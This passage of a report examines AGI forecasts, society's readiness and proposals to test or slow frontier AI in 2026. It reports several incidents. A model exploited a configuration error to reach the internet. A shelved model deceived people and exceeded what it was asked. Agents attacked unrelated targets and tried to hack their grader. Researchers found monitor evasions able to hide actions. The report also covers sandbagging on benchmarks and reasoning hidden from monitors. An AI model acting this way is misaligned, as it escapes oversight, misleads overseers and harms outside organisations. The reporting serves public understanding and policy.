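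Ordinary work is also messier than a test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Naam estimated from general benchmark scores that the best models as of 1 September should have had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. That was 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal work (roughly twelve minutes) and 177 times the horizon in Google's (roughly nine minutes). He also found that the gap had widened between June and October.

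Part of that gap comes from Naam's choice of comparison. METR's figure of up to 27 hours, published in November, is for 50% reliability, and a model's horizon at 80% is considerably shorter. Naam's 26.7 hours is therefore much longer than anything METR had measured at 80%, so his argument is stronger against people who extend the trend than against METR's measurements. Some of the tasks that staff give to AI may also be impossible for anyone, an objection he discusses. But even if he is wrong by a factor of ten, AI would be reliable on real research tasks of only an hour or two, and a forecast for 2028 should allow for that.

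Noise in the measurements can mislead both optimists and pessimists. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks, a new model reached an estimated 12 hours, up from five, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) judged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast had been much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, although the harder tasks make the two difficult to compare.

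### How much AI speeds up AI research

The evidence that changed forecasters' views most that autumn came from inside Anthropic. METR's investigators spent eleven weeks examining the company's data and interviewing staff. They measured progress with an index that combines scores from many tests. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on this index before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since. METR's central estimate is that progress became 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the tests' difficulty, the central estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

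METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used this to estimate that AI alone gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, which is roughly the original pace of 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9.

Outsiders can't check the most important part of the argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's investigators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR also acknowledged that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on why progress sped up, though METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate and its conclusion may still be right. The index also has the same bias towards checkable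 work as the time horizons.

What the finding implies for 2028 depends on whether the acceleration compounds. If progress stays at twice its old speed, the two years to October 2028 will produce roughly four years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. If better models keep making research faster, and faster research keeps producing better models, the total could be far larger. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that a naive extrapolation of this feedback loop leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is naive because the loop would slow down if researchers had to wait for computing time or if AI remained poor at choosing what to study. METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

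### Forecasters who moved, and some who didn't

*AI 2027* published new forecasts on 10 November, five days after METR's report, which it cited as the biggest single reason for them. It now forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of its forecasters, gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

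They also give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, there will be AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all office work. That is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI, and the date is at least nine months before Hassabis's range begins.

Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. Several of the methods rely on the same evidence from Anthropic, so the range is less reassuring than it looks. Their main model had also just made a poor prediction. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November. They adjusted the model to fit METR's estimate and admitted that they could not yet confidently explain why it had been wrong.

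The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought they had gone slightly too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and said he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano, a safety researcher, gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence capable of overthrowing a government within a year if nobody slows down.

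The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast more than most. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He had spent three months watching AI advance in mathematics and other subjects where a computer can check the answer, and concluded that AI research was similar enough for the same to happen there.

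Patel still holds his long-standing view that AI's inability to learn on the job limits its usefulness. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published eleven days later, he called it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all office work. His new forecast depends on AI automating AI research first and on the resulting systems overcoming the remaining weaknesses. If that research requires the abilities AI still lacks, his argument fails at the first step.

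Shane Legg of Google DeepMind has hardly changed his forecast. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that his average date for human-level AI was 2028, and in September 2026 he still gave even odds of reaching "minimal AGI", his term for a lower bar, by 2028. Each year without AGI rules out some of the early dates in a forecast, which should push its average later, so Legg must have seen enough progress to cancel that effect.

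Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In his debate with Kokotajlo, published on 27 November (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, yet he expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store, and to fold laundry at roughly human speed, by some time in 2027.

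Erdil's two numbers are consistent only if he thinks the chance varies from year to year. With a median of 2040, about 13 years away, a constant yearly chance would give only about 11% before 2029, roughly half of what he said. Full automation may also be harder than the event in his first forecast, since it includes physical work. He seems to expect either a rapid breakthrough in the next two years or a much slower spread of AI through the economy. The 2040 date alone doesn't show the first possibility, and he and Kokotajlo agreed that their odds for it were not hugely different.

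## Is society unprepared for AGI?

By most measures that outsiders can check, society was not ready for AGI in late 2026. That autumn OpenAI, one of the companies closest to building AGI, stopped training its most capable models for eleven days because one of them had got onto the internet. Even the scholars best known for expecting slow change think institutions need serious reform. It is harder to tell how much time those institutions have, because that depends on how quickly AGI would change ordinary life once it was built.

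The claim that society isn't ready for AGI is too broad to test as a whole and is easier to check in four parts: whether developers can make their models safe, whether governments can test those models and respond when something goes wrong, whether workers and their incomes are protected, and whether the public understands what is happening and consents to it. Most of the evidence on these questions comes from the United States and predates Hassabis's October interview, so it can help assess his warning but doesn't show how people reacted to it.

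### Three views of the problem

Many of the people who think time is short run AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN Security Council in September that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable, and he called for global standards, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. Leaders of other frontier laboratories have also asked for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. President Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman went a little further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, where they argue for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Like Hassabis in May, they reason that institutions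 change more slowly than AI and need a head start.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor think this reasoning skips several steps. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They call those technologies "normal" too, so the word doesn't imply that AI's effects will be small.

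"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes three steps that happen at different speeds. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations change how they work to use those products. The last step usually takes longest. When factories first bought electric motors, many owners put one large motor where the steam engine had stood and gained little. The big gains came about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had rebuilt their factories so that each machine could have its own motor. If AI follows the same pattern, the arrival of AGI in a laboratory would be an early step in a process lasting decades.

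Narayanan and Kapoor refined this view in 2026 but kept it. In a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, published as *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that the framework holds unless there is a "future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself. He also said that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, although he expected future jobs to be radically different. In October, he said on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026) that AI is similar enough to past revolutions for them to serve as a road map.

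In November Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani founded a research organisation called STABL. In their announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they write that advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change and broad societal resilience". They criticise both executives who expect superintelligence to sweep aside every obstacle and people who want to shield existing professions and rules from any change. Their example is medicine. AI may well find drugs faster, but patients won't benefit much sooner if clinical trials still take years, so somebody should work out how to speed up trials without making them less safe.

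Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Altman about speed and about what to do first, but they don't think today's institutions are good enough. People who quote "normal technology" to show that there's nothing to prepare for have therefore misread the phrase. This misreading was common enough in 2025 that *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) has a section headed "Normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable".

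Other critics object to the question itself. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) argues that the terms people use for AI distort their understanding of it and "misdirect public concern". One of Sinha's examples is Trump, who told the UN General Assembly in September that he now preferred to say "super intelligence". In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace the whole debate to 1990s science fiction, particularly Vernor Vinge's stories and essays about a coming singularity. If nobody agrees on what AGI is, officials cannot act on a call to prepare for it.

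That is a fair criticism of the slogan. Brockman and Shane Legg disagreed in September about whether AGI already existed, so a government that planned to act on its arrival wouldn't know when to start. But people regularly prepare for things they can't define or date precisely. A hospital can store masks without knowing which virus will cause the next pandemic. However they define AGI, a company can check whether its models stay within the systems it confines them to, and a ministry can check whether laid-off workers will have an income.

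### OpenAI's pause and the model it shelved

Recent incidents at OpenAI provide the best evidence on whether developers can make their models safe. In July, the company's AI agents were involved in a security incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited that incident and early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety policy. Axios reported that OpenAI was also pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI released Astra in early September.

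A research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access on 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these, barred internet access during training and resumed on 1 October.

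During the pause, on 28 September, OpenAI also confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it did only what it had permission to do, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done.

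These events are evidence of both failure and a working response. OpenAI's containment failed, and its newer model was less trustworthy than the older one in ways that matter for an agent working unsupervised, so greater ability doesn't reliably bring better behaviour. But OpenAI noticed both problems, disclosed them and gave up a product meant to power ChatGPT and its coding tool, which suggests that it cared about more than speed.

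The pause is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if safety required a greater sacrifice. By METR's measure, the length of tasks AI models can handle doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, an eleven-day delay, a tenth of the doubling time, would shorten the tasks a company's models can handle by about 7%. The shelved model also had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, within weeks. OpenAI's willingness to wait a month doesn't show that it would wait a year, though it may have fixed the faults in that time.

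METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found more problems when they spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its own agents. They found several ways around it, including one that could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. By late October, OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These organisations had not agreed to take part in testing the safety of AI, which is one reason a developer's readiness matters to people outside the company.

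OpenAI doesn't claim to have solved the problem. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it confirmed the shelving, says that a company should have to document its safety measures before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning. Ideally, the documents would amount to a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI calls this "an aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to be as rigorous about AI, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. A new aircraft would not be approved to fly with that kind of uncertainty about its behaviour.

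Few other developers have disclosed so much, so they may be doing better or worse. The Future of Life Institute had a panel of experts grade eight companies for its December 2025 AI Safety Index, and none got better than a D for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human ability. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and the grades predate the 2026 reforms, but OpenAI describes safety cases as something to build towards, which suggests that the panel's grades were reasonable.

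### What governments can test

OpenAI found the problem, designed the remedy and decided when it was safe to resume. METR and Redwood could test the monitoring system because OpenAI gave them access. This arrangement works only as long as a developer wants to cooperate, so it is a weak basis for preparing society for AGI.

Some governments do have capable testers. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Britain's AI Security Institute said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of dangerous requests it would normally refuse. Finding one took the institute's experts about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The institute's tests showed that safeguards had improved a lot, but seven hours of work is still within reach of a patient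 attacker.

Testing has also become harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, was published in February. It warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so tests might miss a dangerous ability before release. It also found that most measures for managing the risks were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of them into law.

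The experts describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Officials who act before they understand a risk may impose rules that don't work, but if they wait for firm evidence, they may act too late. Hassabis has been on both sides of this dilemma in a single year. One way to ease it is to fund testing institutes so that they can gather evidence sooner.

Rankings of countries by "AI readiness" are of limited use in judging whether society is prepared for AGI. The best known, the Government AI Readiness Index from the consultancy Oxford Insights, placed the United States first among 188 governments in 2024. It measures how well placed a government is to use AI in public services, based on factors such as data, infrastructure and the strength of the technology industry. A country can score well and still have no plan for a model that escapes its developer's control. Having many AI companies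 raises a country's score, even though it also gives the government more to oversee.

Only 31% of Americans approved of Trump's handling of AI in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Asked which party would do a better job, 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans, a difference well within the margin of error, while 39% said neither could be trusted. The poll measured opinions of politicians, not what officials can do, but a government that few people trust on AI would find it harder to ask for sacrifices in an emergency.

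### Work and incomes

The US economy grew strongly in the third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate of 4.3% in the government's revised estimate, but the figures show little sign that AI has made workers more productive. Axios reported in November that the upward revision reflected business investment in AI as well as consumer spending. Economists who ask Hassabis where AI is in GDP could by the autumn find it in spending on data centres and chips. This spending is the cost of building AI, and it would raise GDP for a while even if the data centres turned out to be useless.

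Output per hour is a better measure of what people get from using AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1% over the previous year. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the previous two years. If output per hour grew by 2.1% a year for a century, it would be eight times as high. Fitting that century of growth into a decade, as Hassabis expects AGI to do, would take growth of about 23% a year.

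If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, we would expect a modest figure like 2.1%. Their 2025 essay cites a survey from the previous year in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, though it took up at most 3.5% of working hours. Those numbers are old now, but they show that a technology can be widely used without changing the total much. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, published in November 2026 in the historian's newsletter How to Think About Technology, similarly observed that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

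The same figure is also consistent with a large effect that hasn't arrived yet. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed why measured productivity can dip at first when a major technology spreads. Firms spend time retraining staff and redesigning work, and statisticians count those hours but not the value of what the firms are building. Growth picks up once the new methods start to raise output. A single quarter's figure isn't enough to distinguish this pattern from slow adoption. A better test would be whether productivity jumps first in industries that took up AI early, such as software.

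The division of income has changed more noticeably. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, the International Business Times reported in December. Workers' share of income can fall even when their pay rises. If total income grows from 100 to 104 while pay rises by 3%, from 50 to 51.5, the workers' share drops from 50% to 49.5%. The share had also been drifting down for decades before chatbots were widely used, so AI can't be the whole explanation and may not yet be much of it.

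Whether profits grow faster than pay still matters for readiness, because most Americans live on what they earn and payroll taxes fund most of their Social Security pensions. If profits do grow faster, the country has more money to protect people with, but less of it reaches them automatically. These figures show that the damage so far has been small, but they don't measure how well people would be protected if it grew. Unemployment insurance, the main American safety net for people who lose a job, lasts up to 26 weeks in most states. That suits a worker who needs a few months to find similar work, but it does little for someone whose occupation is disappearing.

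*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026) offers an early look at a profession in that position. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months. Almost all responded before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, and well before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, so a survey now would probably find them gloomier.

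The survey records only what people expect, and the most anxious may have been the most likely to reply. Universities also still employed mathematicians to teach. But the respondents were well-informed people describing their own careers, and their outlook changed within months, which casts doubt on the view that professions have decades to adapt. Mathematics may be unusual, because a computer can check a proof and a mathematician doesn't need a regulator's permission to use it. If so, other work with checkable results, such as programming, is likely to change before nursing or law.

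### What the public thinks

In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly, Labow reports. The poll surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Among Democrats, 76% said too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same of protecting workers, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Only about half considered innovation that important, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China, which is Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown.

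Other polls that month found similar concern. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm others than about AI itself. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

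September 2026 was an unusual month, though. Brockman welcomed the AGI era, OpenAI paused its training, and Jacob Coxon's warning on leaving Anthropic made the news. Polls taken during such news will find more concern than polls taken in a quiet month. Over a longer period, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals who worry about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. So the growth in fear is real, but it has come almost entirely from liberals, which could make it harder to pass laws that most people in both parties say they want.

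These numbers don't really show that the public understands AI, because a person can worry about extinction without knowing what a language model is, and few polls test knowledge. They are better evidence of whether the public consents to building AGI. Nobody asked voters whether to build it, and when pollsters ask about the pace of development, most people say it is too fast. However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it, and that they are hopeful about scientific advances but worried about jobs. People might also answer differently if the question mentioned a downside of slowing down, such as waiting longer for a cancer drug.

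All of this describes Americans. In its 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, Ipsos found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. "Society" in Hassabis's warning presumably includes all of them, and it's hard to see how a few companies in California and London could get the consent of people who want such different things.

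### How long the gap will be

If Hassabis is right and AGI exists by October 2029, whether society is ready will depend less on that date than on how long the effects take to spread. Effects that need the cooperation of thousands of organisations will take longer than those a single careless developer can cause.

| Effect | What has to happen before people feel it | A sign from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
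| Break-ins by AI agents | One attacker, or one model that escapes | OpenAI warned more than 100 organisations |
| Upheaval in work that a computer can check | Professionals get access to the model | 70% of young mathematicians lowered their chances |
| New medicines | Clinical trials and regulators' approval | Isomorphic Labs was still preparing its first trial |
| Much faster economic growth | Most firms reorganise their work | Output per hour rose by 2.1% |

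Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for the economy as a whole and weakest for security. A hospital has to trust an AI before using it to help patients, but a criminal can use one without anybody's trust. This is presumably why Kapoor and colleagues now want resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, to be central to managing AI's risks, and call it the most neglected part of that work. This difference also means AGI's harms could well arrive before most of its benefits, especially those in health, where trials take years.

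Slow adoption can even make society less safe, because protective measures have to spread too. In September, OpenAI's agents were testing the company's defences when they found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many web programs rely on. An attacker could have used it to run malicious code on other people's machines. Reuters reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February but had not released a new version. Nobody knew then that the mistake was dangerous, so the fix went unused for months.

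The slow adoption of electricity may also be a poor guide to AGI. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but AGI in Hassabis's sense could itself do much of the planning, training and paperwork that makes adoption slow. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) goes further and argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will be able to do everything people can do, only better. If so, theahura thinks it follows almost by definition that no jobs will be left.

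That conclusion is too quick, since voters may insist on human judges, and patients may want a human nurse even if a machine is more skilled. Liability and ownership issues would also remain, and physical experiments would still take time. But theahura is right that AGI as Hassabis defines it is unlike a motor. If it arrives, the gap seems likely to be longer than one year but much shorter than forty.

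Narayanan makes an exception for AI that improves itself. Kapoor and colleagues tested whether AI agents could carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents produced. METR, by contrast, found that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed. Both results can be true, because an assistant can make researchers much faster without being able to choose a good question. If agents start producing papers that reviewers accept, then by Narayanan's account the case for a long gap will need rethinking.

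Institutions may need longer to respond to AGI than its effects take to appear. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, four years and four months later. A law proposed in October 2026 on the same timetable would take effect in February 2031. If AGI arrives within Hassabis's range, that would be in time only for effects that appear at least 16 to 28 months after it does. Governments can move much faster when they only have to send money. In March 2020, the United States enacted its first large package of pandemic relief, including cheques to most households, sixteen days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. Nobody could train several hundred experts to test frontier models in sixteen days, so if AGI's effects appeared soon after it arrived, safety testing would suffer more than emergency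 income support.

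## Proposals to test, slow or regulate frontier AI

Hassabis wants the United States to create a standards body that would test the most capable AI models before release. Testing would be voluntary for developers at first and later a condition of selling the models in the country. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants developers to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI has supported both ideas, but at the end of November 2026 neither was law in the United States. The European Union already had binding rules for the same models, though a developer could still release one there without passing an outside test.

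### A standards body modelled on Wall Street's

Hassabis set out his plan in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA through compulsory fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it and approves its rules.

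The AI version would have a board that included independent technical experts and people from open-source AI. The body would need a lot of money to hire people whom the laboratories also want and to pay for enough computing power to test very large models. Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry. Federal agencies and the US National Labs, the government research centres that also look after nuclear weapons, would help with tests that bear on national security.

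The body would choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold for each. A model that reached the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether people could download it. Less capable models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Existing laws mostly go by the amount of computation used in training, which is easy to estimate in advance but becomes a poor guide to what a model can do as developers learn to train more efficiently. Benchmark scores are closer to what people worry about, but a developer could avoid scrutiny by training a model to do badly on them, so the body would need some secret tests from the start. Hassabis would instead have it write the first tests in consultation with the laboratories and develop secret ones later.

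Several of Google's competitors liked the plan. In *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, Peers lists Altman, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jack Dorsey of Block among its supporters. Hassabis told Axios that feedback from the Trump administration was "very positive" and that he wanted the body to be operating "before year-end". SiliconANGLE notes that Amodei had suggested something similar a month earlier. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

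Officials also had a practical reason to be interested in a permanent body. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that fears about hacking had already forced them to improvise regulation twice that summer, first for Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A permanent body would at least let developers know the procedure before they finished a model.

### How a model would go through the process

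A laboratory that runs the benchmarks and finds that its model is over the thresholds would be a "Frontier Lab". The body would encourage it to publish technical details of the model, protect the model against theft, vet key staff and pay for safety research.

In the voluntary stage, the laboratory hands over the model on 1 June or later. Testers measure how much it could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. They also give it tasks as an agent, and watch for signs that it is deceiving them or trying to get round its safeguards. They check that people can read its reasoning and that it puts a digital watermark on its images. If they find something alarming on 20 June, the laboratory can fix the problem, delay the launch or go ahead on 1 July anyway.

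Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. After the launch, the laboratory would work with the body on any critical weakness that came to light. The body would revise its tests perhaps every quarter, so later models might face harder ones.

Making the tests compulsory would probably take an act of Congress. FINRA can discipline brokers because federal law requires most of them to join it. Courts may also require a government agency to make the final decision. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel one brokerage firm until the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. A laboratory whose best product was held up in testing would have a strong reason to bring a similar case.

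Hassabis doesn't explain who would decide whether the tests were good enough, or how. The obvious check would be whether models that fail cause more harm than models that pass, but that would mean releasing models that failed, which nobody wants to do. One alternative is to plant faults in a model and see whether the testers find them. The body could start this in its first year.

A bigger gap is that the tests begin only when a model is nearly ready for sale. The OpenAI model that got onto the internet in September was an unreleased research model. A laboratory could also keep a powerful model for its own researchers and use it to build the next one, without ever putting it on the American market.

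News reports disagree about the length of the testing period. Hassabis writes "up to 30 days", but Fortune (2026) reports "at least 30 days" and Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports 30 days. Under Hassabis's wording, a laboratory could hand over its model a week before launch and still follow the procedure.

### Whether bad regulation is worse than none

In October, Hassabis told the Wall Street Journal that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", as quoted by Kanchwala, and argued against regulating a technology before people understand it. Three months earlier, he had proposed a system that could keep a model off the American market.

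The two positions are mostly compatible. The July plan delays compulsory testing until voluntary testing has worked, and it lets the body change its tests every few months without going back to Congress. A law that fixed a list of tests in 2026 could be out of date a year later, and Hassabis could consistently oppose such a law while supporting tests that adapt. He was presumably making the same distinction when he asked for "smart regulation" in Delhi in February.

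They are harder to reconcile on timing. In July he also wrote that progress was "outpacing our understanding of the technology". If lawmakers should wait until people understand AI, and AI keeps advancing faster than that understanding, the right time to legislate will never come. His October forecast also leaves little time to legislate. A body that opened in January 2027 and ran voluntary tests for eighteen months would finish in July 2028, three months before his range for AGI begins, and Congress would still have to pass a law.

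The remark is also too strong as a general rule. If a badly designed test delays a useful product by a month but stops a model from helping somebody start an epidemic, it does much less damage than having no test. Hassabis's argument is stronger for rules that create false confidence, since people may stop looking for dangers once a model has a certificate.

### The DeepMind Institute and readable reasoning

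On 16 September Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, which Hassabis directs with Shane Legg and James Manyika. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes it as a forum for researchers inside and outside Google that aims to make difficult academic work accessible to the public. Constantin reports that in their launch essay the directors name cybersecurity and biological risks as current concerns and worry about losing control of future systems that improve themselves.

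The DeepMind Institute publishes essays and has no power over anyone's models, including Google's. Its website has Hassabis's July plan and new work on economics and ethics, with a warning not to take any of it as Google's official view.

Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who work on safety at Google DeepMind, wrote the new essay most relevant to testing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of scheming. This reasoning is informative because an ordinary language model can do only a limited amount of calculation between words, so it has to write out long chains of reasoning. Some newer designs can carry more of the calculation forward as numbers that nobody can read.

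Shah and Dragan think developers can still prevent this loss of transparency. According to InternetUA, they suggest limiting how many steps in a row a model may compute without leaving a readable trace. Alternatively, regulators could require developers to show that a less readable model is just as easy to monitor. A step limit would suit Hassabis's standards body, because engineers can work out the number of steps from a model's design. The limit wouldn't be enough alone, since a model can leave things out of its written reasoning.

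### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, four days before the institute's launch, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, whether or not they have released the models. Some reports incorrectly describe this as a request only for slower releases. He does not ask companies to stop training, but argues that they should take long enough to make each model safe and that outside evaluators should confirm they have done so.

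Amodei gives two reasons for his change of mind. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, and he feared that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. He was also alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei thinks that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet.

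Amodei did not support the slowdown proposed in 2023 because he couldn't see what researchers would do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone in a sophisticated way, so studying them for deception would have taught researchers little. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes that an extra year or two, spent well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

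His plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

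Anthropic immediately committed to hosting the evaluators. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops and be free to publish their findings. Amodei borrowed the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

Evaluators inside a company would fill the main gap in Hassabis's plan, because they could examine a model while the company was still training it and follow how staff used it before release. But they may not be free to publish everything, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's autumn assessment showed.

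Altman said the same day that OpenAI would make the same commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right" (AP, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures*). Legg agreed with the direction of Amodei's idea but did not promise that Google would do any of it. He told the Financial Times that capabilities must not outrun safety controls, and called the idea "interesting directionally" and "worth considering".

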